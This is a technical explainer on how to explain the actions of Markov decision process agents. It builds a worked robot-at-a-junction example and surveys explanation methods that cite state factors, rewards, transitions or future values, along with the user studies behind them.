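# Four types of explanation for the behaviour of Markov decision process agents: state factors, rewards, transitions and future values

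## Markov decision processes and what it means to explain an action

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It describes the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, how likely each action is to lead to each next situation, and what the agent gains or loses along the way. Engineers use MDPs in self-driving cars, healthcare and communication networks, where results depend partly on chance and each choice affects which choices are available later.

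Solving an MDP gives a good action for every situation, but not the reasons for it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck for a long time. The passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, looking for a chance to pass, or dealing with a fault. The model contains all the numbers behind the decision, but there are far too many to list, so an explanation has to select a few. Some researchers cite facts about the current situation, while others cite the rewards, the transition probabilities, or the situations the action may lead to. Nashed and colleagues classify explanations by which of these four kinds of information they use.

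### The model and its equation

Formally, an MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, d, γ⟩, with these elements:

- S is a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation as far as the model goes.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a, s′) is the immediate payoff for that step.
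- d is the start distribution, the probability of beginning in each state.
- γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much a reward loses for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is two steps away counts as 81.

The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent also knows exactly which state it is in, so it is uncertain only about what comes next.

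A state is usually a combination of values of several variables, called state factors. One robot problem in the 2025 article has four factors: the robot's column and row on a 9-by-6 grid, the time left before it breaks down (0 to 5), and the kind of place it is in (normal, suited to repairs, or dangerous). Together they allow 972 combinations. Factors matter for explanation because they let us describe a state as "it was about to break down" instead of "it was in state 611", which would tell a person nothing useful.

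A policy π is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The value of a state under that policy, V<sup>π</sup>(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from there onward. The Q-value, Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a), is the value of taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. (Nashed and colleagues write it as V with the action as a superscript.) An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, here split into two lines:

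$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a)$$

In the first line, the square bracket gives the value of one outcome s′, which is the reward for the step plus the value of the state it leads to, discounted by γ because that value lies one step ahead. Multiplying by T weights each outcome by its probability, and summing over all outcomes gives the Q-value of action a. The max in the second line picks the action with the largest Q-value, which is the action the optimal policy prescribes.

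Each line uses the other's result, so the value of a state depends on the values of the states after it, which in turn depend on later states. Value iteration, a standard solution method, starts with arbitrary values, computes both lines for every state, and repeats with the new values until they converge.

Apart from the discount factor, only four terms in the equation can make an action rank highest: the state s, the transition probabilities T, the rewards R and the future values V*. Each of the four types of explanation corresponds to one of these terms.

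### A robot at a junction

A simplified version of the article's robot problem illustrates the equation. It keeps the original's probabilities and payoffs at one junction but drops its step costs, breakdowns and hazards. The robot can go Left, which leads to cell A or B, or Right, which leads to cell C or D. Each cell has only one onward move, which gives a payoff and ends the task.

| Action | Next cell | Probability | Payoff for the way on | Probability × payoff |
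|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 0.6 | −50 | −30 |
| Left | B | 0.4 | +80 | +32 |
| Right | C | 0.01 | +100 | +1 |
| Right | D | 0.99 | −40 | −39.6 |

The step out of the junction gives no reward, and future rewards are not discounted. The formal definition requires γ below 1 so that an infinite sequence of rewards has a finite sum, but this task ends after two steps, so it needs no discount. The value of each cell therefore equals the reward for the step onward from it. Left has a Q-value of −30 + 32 = 2 and Right has a Q-value of 1 − 39.6 = −38.6, so the robot goes Left.

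An observer could well find this strange, because the most likely result of going Left is a loss of 50 and the biggest reward on the map is to the Right.

Three state factors describe the robot's situation before it moves: its position (junction or corridor), whether it is at a service point (no or yes), and its battery level (high or low). The robot's policy is to repair itself at a service point, and otherwise to go Left at the junction and Up in the corridor. It is now at the junction, with no service point and a high battery. The table gives the action and the value for this state and for the three states that differ from it in one factor.

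| State | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, no service point, high battery (current) | Left | 2 |
| Same, but in the corridor | Up | 0 |
| Same, but with a service point | Repair | 5 |
| Same, but with a low battery | Left | −18 |

A low battery lowers the worth of every action by 20, so it makes the robot's prospects worse without changing their order.

### Fact and foil

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen. On this view, the question "Why did the robot go Left?" is incomplete because it doesn't name the alternative. The full question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. Miller takes these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. For an MDP agent,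 the fact is the action it took and the foil is another action.

Whether an explanation answers the question depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good reply if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either. Similarly, "Because there is no service point here" explains why the robot went Left rather than repairing itself, but not why it went Left rather than Right. Explaining that requires a different reason, such as the poor payoff beyond D.

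Miller distinguishes foils from counterfactuals. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as going Right, and is supplied by the person asking for the explanation. A counterfactual is a case in which the supposed cause is absent. For example, if the way on from D gave a reward of +40 instead of −40, Right would be worth 40.6 and the robot would take it. An explanation method can use a counterfactual like this to test whether something was a reason for the action.

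Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some questions are simply requests for the causal history of a fact, usually made out of curiosity, and that people ask for a contrast when something unexpected happens. This disagreement has limited relevance to MDP agents. One could read "Why Left?" as "Why Left rather than anything else?", but Lipton objects that this amounts to asking for all the causes, which in an MDP could include much of the model. Lipton also requires a fact and its foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two actions available to an agent in the same state automatically meet this condition.

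Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where Q really happened on another occasion. "Why did the robot go Left here, but Up a minute ago?" is a question of the second kind. The robot had the same model and policy both times, so an answer has to start from what differed between the two states. Asking why the robot went Left rather than Right allows a much wider range of answers.

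### From the question to a sentence

Nashed and colleagues divide explanation into four steps. They say a close reading of Miller inspired these steps, although Miller never lists them. A system must determine the fact and the foil, find the causes, select some of those causes, and put the selection into a form a person can understand. They call each step a difficult open research question. Their own work is mostly on finding causes, and they assume that something else has already determined which question the explanation must answer.

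That assumption hides a difficulty, because people seldom state their foils. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

To find out how listeners infer the foil in a why-question, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 15 short scenarios to 200 people in four groups. One group read a why-question about each scenario and chose the foil that the questioner had in mind. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could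 happen next. So a system that guesses the foil should probably look for an action that the person, having seen what the agent did, thinks it could have taken instead, since predictions made before the action are a weaker guide. However, the participants picked from three prepared options, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to people watching robots.

Letting a language model guess the foil looks risky. Besch and Gerstenberg ran the task on four models. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models did so in 6 and 5. The models' judgments of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they chose. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil. This is easy with an MDP agent,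 because the set of actions is finite and an interface can offer the alternatives as a menu.

Once the question is fixed, it still has too many correct answers. A large enough change in the payoff beyond D would send the robot Right, and so would a large enough change in the odds of reaching D, so neither can be singled out as *the* cause. MDPs have an advantage over opaque systems because the candidate causes are explicit variables in the model. Nashed and colleagues test them with a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations for calculating the effects of a change.

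Miller argues that extracting a causal chain and showing it to someone is causal attribution rather than explanation, and that most lay users could not interpret the chain. People rarely want the complete cause of an event and instead expect one or two causes. Which causes they find natural depends partly on the foil and partly on well-studied psychological biases. Choosing which causes to present therefore requires knowledge of people as well as of the model.

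Nashed and colleagues worded their explanations with a fixed template consisting of the agent, its action, the word "because", and a list of reasons, each with a prepared phrase. They do not claim that this is better than other wordings or other media. The template uses "because" even when the method behind the explanation never tests for causes, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence what kind of analysis produced it.

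### The four types

Explanans is the philosophers' word for whatever does the explaining, and the 2025 article uses the same form for the plural. The classification sorts explanations by their explanans. Its formal statement, Definition 5 in the article, is one line: "Y-type explanations use explanans X ⊂ Y." Y is a class of variables in the decision model, and X is the set of variables from that class that the explanation cites. There are four choices for Y:

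| Type | Explanans | Sample sentence for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| F | State factors | The robot went Left because it was at the junction and there was no service point. |
| R | Rewards | The robot went Left because the way on from B pays 80 and the way on from D costs 40. |
| T | Transition probabilities | The robot went Left because Right leads to D 99 times in 100. |
| V | Future states and their values | The robot went Left because it may reach B, a state worth 80. |

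All four sentences are true of the same action. The R and V sentences are so similar only because each cell is one step from the end, so its value equals a single payoff. In a longer task, the value of a state would combine many possible rewards, and the two sentences would give a listener different information.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a preprint by the same four researchers, Nashed, Mahmud, Goldman and Zilberstein (2022), gave an earlier version of the definition in which the explanans was a single element of Y. The later version makes it a set, which suits explanations that cite several variables at once, like the F and R sentences in the table.

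Nashed and colleagues found the four types in the literature rather than deriving them from a theory, and they concede that grouping variables by meaning may be hard to justify from first principles. They cite only two papers for state factors, three for rewards, and one each for transitions and future values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, gives the grouping some support. One of its categories collects work that makes the state space, the transition function or the reward function readable for people. This division is similar, although it leaves out values and the work does not aim to answer why-questions.

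The explanation types use two kinds of counterfactual. An F-type explanation keeps the model and policy fixed and changes the agent's state. For example, if there had been a service point, the robot would have repaired itself. R-type and T-type explanations keep the state fixed and change the rewards or the transition probabilities, respectively, so that the agent would have planned differently. Nashed and colleagues express the contrast as "X is true in my current state" against "X is true about my current world". Values are harder to place in either group because a solver computes them from the rewards and transition probabilities.

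All four types can explain an agent's choice of action, but none can explain the outcome. Suppose the robot goes Left, lands in A and loses 50. An explanation of any type can account for the choice of Left, which was the better choice at the junction despite the loss. If the robot's owner asks why it ended up in A rather than B, the only explanation in the model is that A had a probability of 0.6.

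## State factors: explaining an action by the agent's current situation

Emergencies in power plants are rare, so new operators have little practice in handling them and experienced operators may forget what to do. *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer assistant that trains operators for emergencies on a simulator. The trainee uses valves to bring the water in a tank called the drum back to a safe level. An MDP supplies the best action in each state, and four state factors describe the plant: drum pressure, main steam flow, feed-water flow and electricity generation.

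When a trainee departs from the plan, the assistant needs to give both the right action and the reading that made it right. A trainee who hears only "close the feed-water valve" does not learn when to close it next time.

At first, a human expert wrote the explanations. Each one gave the recommended action, a reason in words, and a diagram of the plant with one factor highlighted. In one example, the action is to close the feed-water valve, and the diagram highlights generation because the main reason for the action is that the plant is producing no electricity.

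In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) tested these explanations on ten people with different levels of experience, split into two groups. Both groups received suggested actions and error messages during training, but only one received explanations. Both then faced similar emergencies without the assistant. The group that had seen explanations needed significantly fewer tries to reach the goal without errors. Ten people is a very small sample. A person also wrote the explanations, so the experiment shows little about explanations that a program selects.

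### How the method picks a factor

Writing explanations by hand took the expert a long time, so the researchers looked for a way to automate it. They noticed that every explanation started from one factor, the one that the expert considered most important in the current situation. They called it the relevant variable. Their program looks for it in five steps:

1. Take the current state and pick one factor.
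2. Give that factor each of its possible values in turn, keeping all the other factors as they are.
3. Look up the value of each resulting state. The gap between the highest and the lowest is the factor's relevance.
4. Do the same for every other factor, and choose the factor with the largest gap.
5. If several factors tie, count how many of the altered states have a different best action, and choose the factor with the highest count.

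Writing N<sub>X</sub>(s) for the set of states that match s in everything except possibly factor X, the two measures are:

$$\text{value relevance of } X = \max_{s' \in N_X(s)} V^*(s') \;-\; \min_{s' \in N_X(s)} V^*(s')$$

$$\text{action relevance of } X = \text{number of } s' \in N_X(s) \text{ with } \pi^*(s') \neq \pi^*(s)$$

The calculation is quick because the planner has already solved the MDP, so the program only has to look up stored values and actions. In the 972-state robot problem from the 2025 article, it would check 20 altered states: eight other columns, five other rows, five other times to failure and two other kinds of place.

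*Policy Explanation* defines value relevance slightly differently, as the largest change from the current state's value. The two definitions agree when a factor has two possible values but can differ when it has more. If the value of a robot's state is 10 with a full battery, 0 with a half-full one and −10 with an empty one, then the battery's relevance when half-full is 20 by the formula above but 10 by the paper's definition.

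Once the program has the relevant variable, it builds a sentence using a knowledge base of frames, which are linked, structured records about the plant's actions, components and variables. It uses the action, the state and the relevant variable to choose which frames to open. It then fills a template with the purpose of the action, the importance of the variable and a description of the component involved, all taken from those frames. Novices get more background than advanced operators. If the component is the feed-water valve, for instance, an intermediate user also reads about control valves and a novice reads about valves in general.

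The frames contain engineering knowledge that the MDP lacks. This makes the text more useful to a trainee, but it also means that only part of the explanation comes from the planner. The MDP determines the action and the highlighted factor, but a person wrote the stated purpose of the action beforehand, and the program never checks that purpose against the planner's rewards.

Elizalde and colleagues compared the program's choice of variable with the expert's in ten cases, and the two matched every time. Random guessing among four variables would match all ten about once in a million attempts. In some cases, several variables tied on the change in value, and the count of changed actions broke the tie.

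*Policy Explanation* tested the measures separately on 30 states and found that both generally agreed strongly with the expert. Elizalde and colleagues preferred the change in value, at least for the power plant, because it gave more specific answers with very high accuracy. The count of changed actions is coarse, so ties are likely. It also favours factors with many possible values, since a grid column with eight alternatives has more chances to change the action than a yes-or-no factor.

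These results show that the program picks the factor an expert would pick, but that factor may not be the reason for the planner's action. The expert judged what mattered most in the plant and could do so without knowing how the MDP had ranked the actions.

### Change in value and change in action

The robot at the junction shows how far apart the measures can be. Its current state (at the junction, no service point, high battery) has a value of 2, and its action is Left. Changing one factor at a time gives:

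| Factor changed | Change in value | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, from high to low | 20 | None, still Left |
| Service point, from no to yes | 3 | Repair instead of Left |
| Position, from junction to corridor | 2 | Up instead of Left |

The battery scores much higher than the other factors on change in value. Because there is no tie, the program would not consider the actions, and it would explain that the robot went Left because its battery was high. That is a bad explanation, since the robot would also have gone Left with a low battery. Measured by change in action, the battery has no relevance, while position and the service point each have a relevance of 1.

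The measures disagree because the value of a state depends on how large the best Q-value is, while the action depends only on which Q-value is largest. A low battery lowers every Q-value equally, so the value falls but Left stays ahead of Right by 40.6. Conversely, when two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a small change in a factor can change which action is chosen while barely changing the value of the state.

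We can therefore use the change in value to find what the robot's prospects depend on, and the change in action to find what its choice depends on. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, similarly separate an agent's behaviour, meaning its choice of action, from the outcomes of its actions and from predictions of those outcomes. They use a different calculation for each. They argue that earlier work often failed to distinguish these three, and that the resulting explanations can be ambiguous, misleading or wrong. They are criticising methods that use Shapley values to divide credit among factors, but the criticism also applies here. A state's value is a prediction of future reward, so a factor that has a large effect on it explains the prediction but may not affect the agent's behaviour.

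The change in value probably agreed so well with the expert because operators in an emergency act to correct whatever is going wrong. The reading that most threatens the plant is therefore usually also the one that determines the right action. The robot's battery is different because going Left does nothing about it. A value-based explanation may work well for an agent whose job is to keep readings within safe limits, but badly for one whose prospects depend on things its next action cannot affect.

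Reversing the order of the steps seems better for explaining why an agent chose an action. The program would first keep only the factors that can change the action, then use the change in value to break ties. For the robot, the first step leaves position and the service point, and the second picks the service point because its change in value is 3, against 2 for position. But a person could reasonably want both, since the robot would have acted differently if either had been different.

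The battery can still matter in other situations. Nashed and colleagues ran their method on several versions of the robot problem, giving each cause a responsibility score for how strongly it affects the action. At the junction, with three steps left before a breakdown, the time to failure was not a cause of going Left. In another version, the robot was one cell further left, with two steps remaining and a goal worth 90 ahead of it. There the time to failure was the strongest cause, at 0.85, against 0.68 for the location and 0.60 for the kind of place. The robot would have broken down on the way if it had headed straight for the goal. A designer therefore can't use one list of important factors for every explanation.

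### When changing one factor is not enough

Both of Elizalde's measures change one factor at a time, which gives misleading results when an action has more than one sufficient reason. For example, a robot might slow down whenever the floor is wet or the light is poor. If the floor is wet and the light is poor, the robot would still slow down after a change to either factor alone. A test that changes one factor at a time would therefore show no effect from either factor, even though each is a sufficient reason to slow down.

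*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this by searching further from the current state. The user lists the factors and marks each as numerical or categorical. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each categorical factor that differs. The program looks up the policy's action in every state at distance one, and continues to a state's neighbours only if the action there is the same as in the current state. It needs no access to rewards, transition probabilities or the inner workings of the policy.

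The search produces the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the current one in which the agent does the same thing, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the nearest states in which it does something else. The robot on the wet floor has a single minimal counterfactual, two changes away, where the floor is dry and the light is good. For the robot at the junction, the robustness region contains the current state and the same state with a low battery, and the minimal counterfactuals are the state with a service point and the state in the corridor. A person can see from this which factors matter and that the battery does not.

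Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They compared a policy at three stages of training:

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is on the passenger's cell | Drives into a wall; region of 9 states | Picks up; region of 3 | Picks up; region of 3 |
| Taxi must drive south to the passenger | Not reported | Drives north; region of 1 | Drives south; region of 125 |

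The three states in the trained policy's pick-up region differ only in the passenger's destination. This is correct, because picking someone up should depend on where the taxi and the passenger are, not on the destination. When the taxi has to drive south, a large region is a good sign, because many combinations of passenger and destination call for the same move. We therefore need to know how specific an action should be before we can judge the size of its region. In a different grid game, the researchers found a location where the region for moving forward had only two states. Almost any change in the agent's position or direction made it turn instead, which they took as a sign of a brittle policy.

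The results also depend on how the user defines the factors. If position is a single categorical factor, the corridor is one step from the junction, but if the user enters row and column numbers instead, it may be three steps away. The service point would then be the only minimal counterfactual, and position would drop out of the explanation even though the policy had not changed. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the choice of factors limits the quality of their explanations.

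A different approach is to look for conditions that are enough to produce the action, rather than changes that would prevent it. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, define a cause of a set of states as a set of conditions on the factors that meets two requirements. Every valid state that satisfies the conditions must belong to the set, and no smaller selection of the conditions may be enough to guarantee this. (At least one valid state must satisfy them, so that an impossible combination cannot count.)

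They use the definition to find why some states have a property, such as a high risk that an electric taxi will run out of charge. They then merge states that share the same causes to make a large MDP smaller. They don't use it to explain actions, but it can do so if we take the set to be all the states in which the policy chooses a given action. For the robot on the wet floor, it gives two separate causes of slowing down, the wet floor and the poor light. For the robot at the junction, it gives one cause of going Left, which combines being at the junction with the absence of a service point.

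Finding these causes takes a lot of computation, because Schmidt and colleagues' method has to analyse the entire MDP first. They suggest computing causes on a small version of a problem and reusing them on larger ones, and in their experiments the causes often carried over.

Engineers sometimes write the policy themselves instead of solving for it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) covers behaviour trees, which are control programs built as a hierarchy of checks and actions. It describes each state by a set of variables, as a factored MDP does, and defines counterfactual queries about the system's decisions. It also counts doing nothing as an action, which is useful because people are at least as likely to ask why a robot is standing still as why it is moving.

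### Counterfactual states that the agent could never reach

Hypothetically changing a factor can create a state that the agent will never be in. Nashed and colleagues criticise Elizalde's method because a factor can count as important even if the agent cannot reach the altered state from its current one.

The article's own robot problem has a similar weakness. One of its factors is the kind of place the robot is in. At the junction, the fact that the place is normal counts as a cause of going Left, because the robot would repair itself if the place were suited to repairs. But the map fixes the kind of place at each location, so the junction can never be suited to repairs. The article's algorithm tries every possible value of a factor and does not rule out combinations that cannot occur.

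How serious this is depends on which states we think should be allowed. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent could ever have been in the altered state than whether it can get there from its current one. Suppose a robot that cannot recharge turns back because its battery is low. It can never return to a state with a full battery, so the stricter test would rule out "because its battery is low", which is the explanation a person would want. The looser test allows it if the robot could have arrived at the same point with a fuller battery, for example by taking a shorter route.

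Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a cause easily accommodates this requirement because it considers only valid states. In their smallest taxi example, the factors (nine grid positions, six battery levels, and whether the passenger is on board) allow 108 combinations, but the MDP has only 93 states. If we apply the definition to the robot and exclude states with a service point at a junction, being at the junction is enough to guarantee that the robot goes Left, so the missing service point is no longer part of the cause. A listener who doesn't know the map might still like to hear that there is no service point, but this already follows from the robot being at the junction.

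Elashkin and Grumberg, by contrast, deliberately include states that the agent may never reach. They say this lets a user examine the policy's logic in situations that would not arise in normal operation. This is useful to a developer, who could learn in advance that the robot would stop and try to repair itself if a faulty sensor reported a service point at the junction.

However, an impossible alternative is more likely to confuse the person watching the robot than to help them. It may also reveal little about a policy learned from experience. An exact solver such as value iteration computes an action for every state in the model, including the impossible ones, but training may never have included the altered state. The learned policy's action there could then be more or less accidental, which would make it weak evidence about why the robot acted as it did in the real state.

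### Reading the factors off a decision tree

The methods so far start from one state and alter it. Another approach builds a simple copy of the whole policy and looks at which factors the copy uses. Nashed and colleagues, who credit this approach to Brázdil and colleagues (2015) and, later, to Russell and Santos (2019), describe it as fitting a decision tree to the policy and then analysing the tree's decision nodes to find the state factors that most influence immediate reward.

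A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A tree for the junction robot needs only two questions. The first is whether there is a service point. If there is, the action is Repair. If there isn't, the second question is where the robot is, and the action is Left at the junction and Up in the corridor. The tree reproduces the policy in all eight combinations of the three factors without a question about the battery. We can explain why the robot went Left by following its path through the tree, which shows that there was no service point and the robot was at the junction.

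The order of the questions can affect the explanation. A tree that started with the question about position would prescribe the same actions, but every path would include position. If a robot stopped for repairs at a service point in the corridor, the explanation would include both the corridor and the service point, although the robot would have stopped at a service point anywhere. The conditions on a path are sufficient for the action, but some of them may be unnecessary.

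When a policy is large, a tree small enough to read will usually get some states wrong. If it is wrong about the state in question, its path leads to an action the agent did not take, and the explanation is worthless. A program can easily detect this by comparing the tree's action with the policy's before showing anyone the explanation. It is harder to detect a tree that gives the right action but uses conditions other than those the policy depends on.

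Immediate reward is also a narrow measure of influence, because it covers only the next step. The robot gets no reward for the step out of the junction whichever way it goes, so immediate reward cannot distinguish Left from Right. Because the method uses reward to rank state factors, it is also debatable whether it is purely F-type.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) updates the idea with a method that fits an interpretable model only to the agent's behaviour near the state in question, so one small tree does not have to cover all of the agent's behaviour. A language model then turns the decision path into ordinary sentences. The path is meant to keep the language model from inventing reasons, which matters because participants in the accompanying studies had trouble spotting invented facts. Elizalde's templates avoided this risk, but somebody had to write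 a frame for every component and action.

### Taking the policy as given

F-type explanations hold the policy fixed, whether or not it is a good one, so they do not explain the policy itself. In the causal model that Nashed and colleagues build for state factors, the rewards, transition probabilities, start distribution and discount factor are all part of the background, so they cannot count as causes in the analysis.

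This may not matter much to a power-plant trainee, who already knows that the aim is to keep the drum at a safe level and mainly needs to learn which readings call for which actions. Someone checking whether the agent is working properly needs more. Suppose an engineer meant to enter a payoff of +40 for the way on from D but typed −40 by mistake. The robot now goes Left, when it would have gone Right with the correct number. The F-type explanation is that the robot was at the junction and there was no service point, which is true but gives the engineer no hint of the mistake.

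State factors also cannot explain why the robot went Left rather than Right, because it does not go Right in any of the eight combinations of position, service point and battery.

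## Rewards: explaining an action by what the agent is paid for

Unlike state factors, rewards can explain why the robot went Left rather than Right, because different rewards would have sent it Right.

To find which rewards could reverse the choice, we change one payoff at a time and keep everything else fixed. A change has to close the gap of 40.6 between the Q-values of Left and Right, and its effect is the size of the change multiplied by the probability of getting that payoff. Nashed and colleagues let rewards range from −100 to 100 in their version of the problem. Within those limits, only two of the four payoffs can reverse the choice:

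| Payoff | Probability | Robot goes Right if the payoff is | Possible within −100 to 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 beyond A | 0.6 | below about −117.7 | No |
| +80 beyond B | 0.4 | below −21.5 | Yes |
| +100 beyond C | 0.01 | above 4,160 | No |
| −40 beyond D | 0.99 | above about 1 | Yes |

The 100 is the biggest reward on the map, but it is already at the upper limit, and the robot would have only a 1% chance of getting it. The −50 is the most likely result of going Left, but lowering it to −100 would reduce the value of Left by only another 30. In the full problem, Nashed and colleagues found the same two causes, with responsibility scores of 0.55 for the −40 and 0.30 for the 80.

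Which rewards count as causes depends on the limits set on their values and on changing only one reward at a time. If rewards could fall to −200, the −50 would also be a cause. If the 80 were 0, lowering the −50 to −65 would be enough to make the robot go Right.

In a larger MDP, altering one reward can change the values of many states, so this test may require solving the model again for every change. Most reward-based methods avoid that work because they keep the rewards fixed and split an action's value into the contributions of different rewards.

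### Counting visits to rewarding states

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from another way of writing the value of a policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

Here λ is the occupancy frequency, the expected number of times the agent visits state s if it starts in s₀ and follows the policy. With discounting, a visit t steps ahead counts as γ<sup>t</sup> of a visit. The value is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the reward there. If the robot goes Left, it visits A 0.6 times and B 0.4 times on average, so the value is 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 80 = 2.

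A model with millions of states would have millions of terms, so Khan and colleagues combine the states that earn the same reward into one term. Each term can fill a sentence template, which gives the action, the situation it is likely to lead to and the expected number of visits. If the action leads there at least twice as often as any other, the sentence adds that this number is higher than for any other action. If the action leads there more often but less than twice as often, the sentence adds only that the number is "as high" as for any other action, so a reader can't tell a small lead from a tie.

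A true sentence of this kind can also support a bad action. Going Right takes the robot to C more often than going Left does, and C leads to the biggest reward. Khan and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that the terms in it must prove that the action is the best one. The clearest statement of the test is in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a later paper by the same three researchers. If E is the set of terms in the explanation, its utility is:

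$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i\, r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j\, r_{\min}$$

V<sub>E</sub> counts each term in the explanation at its real reward and each omitted term at the lowest possible reward. The explanation is sufficient if V<sub>E</sub> is higher than the Q-value of every other action. To find the smallest sufficient set, the program calculates how much including each term would raise V<sub>E</sub>, λ<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>), and adds terms from the largest increase downwards until the set is sufficient. A sufficient set always exists, though it may have to include every term.

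We can ignore the robot's step out of the junction, which gives no reward either way. The lowest reward is −50, so with no terms included, Left would count as −50, which is worse than Right's −38.6. Including B adds 0.4 × 130 = 52 and raises the total to 2, so B alone is enough. The explanation is that going Left takes the robot to B about 0.4 times, more often than any other action.

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Khan and colleagues show that, under the worst-case rule, these changes leave the explanation unchanged too. A designer who sees a different explanation therefore knows that the model has changed in some other way.

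### How long the explanations are

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. The first was a course adviser for computer science students, who had to pass six elective courses in three terms and cover three subject areas. It had 117.4 million states, and its transition probabilities came from the records of about 14,000 undergraduates. The second was a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Its explanations were meant for a caregiver who wants to check the prompts. The table gives the number of starting states that needed an explanation of each length.

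| Terms needed | Course advising | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 142 |
| 3 | 0 | 94 |
| 4 | 0 | 119 |
| 5 | not possible | 2 |
| 6 | not possible | 25 |

The course adviser had only four possible terms, so short explanations were likely. The handwashing result is more impressive because its explanations never needed more than six of 19 possible terms. Explanations usually needed more terms when the best two actions were close in value. In the course adviser, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best one when one term was enough, and 81% as much when two were needed.

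Short explanations were not always clear. In one handwashing explanation, the recommended action was to do nothing, partly because this was likely to lead to "no prompt" about 12.71 times. That figure is a discounted count, which can reach at most about 20 over 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. It is neither a probability nor a number of occasions a caregiver could observe. Khan and colleagues accept that discounted counts may need explaining. The templates also leave out the reward, so the caregiver must already know that the system is rewarded for staying silent.

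Visit counts are much simpler in the models covered by Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*. Their method requires that actions have certain outcomes, that the agent never stops, that it can get from any state to any other, and that all rewards are positive and belong to states. Under those conditions, an optimal agent collects each reward never, once or forever. The value of collecting a single reward r forever is:

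$$\gamma^{\delta} \times \frac{r}{1-\gamma^{\varphi}}$$

where δ is the number of steps to the reward and φ is the number of steps in the shortest loop back to it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every loop takes two steps. A reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 31.1, and a reward of 6 that is one step away is worth 28.4. If these are the only two places to settle, the agent ends up at the 10.

Bertram and Wei can mark every state on a map with the reward that the agent will eventually pursue from there, without first computing the policy. They also calculate how much of a state's value comes from each reward that the agent collects. If a detour to pick up a one-off reward raises the value from 30 to 40, the detour contributes 25% of the value. This shows clearly what the agent is aiming for, but few practical problems meet the method's conditions, which include actions with certain outcomes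 and no negative rewards. The junction robot meets neither of these two conditions.

### What students thought of the explanations

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each. The program explained three of them and human advisers explained the other two. The students' 111 ratings of the program's explanations were mixed:

| Response | Share of ratings |
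|---|---|
| Believed the explanation was accurate | 76% |
| Got extra information that helped with the decision | 71% |
| Wanted more information than it gave | 69% |
| Understood it without any other information | 59% |

Only 11% of the students found the program's explanations alone most convincing, compared with 32% for the advisers' alone and 57% for both together. The study had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, and it recorded students' opinions but did not test their understanding. In 26 of the 111 cases, the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of those the explanation changed the student's mind. The explanations could therefore persuade people, but a wrong explanation might also do so.

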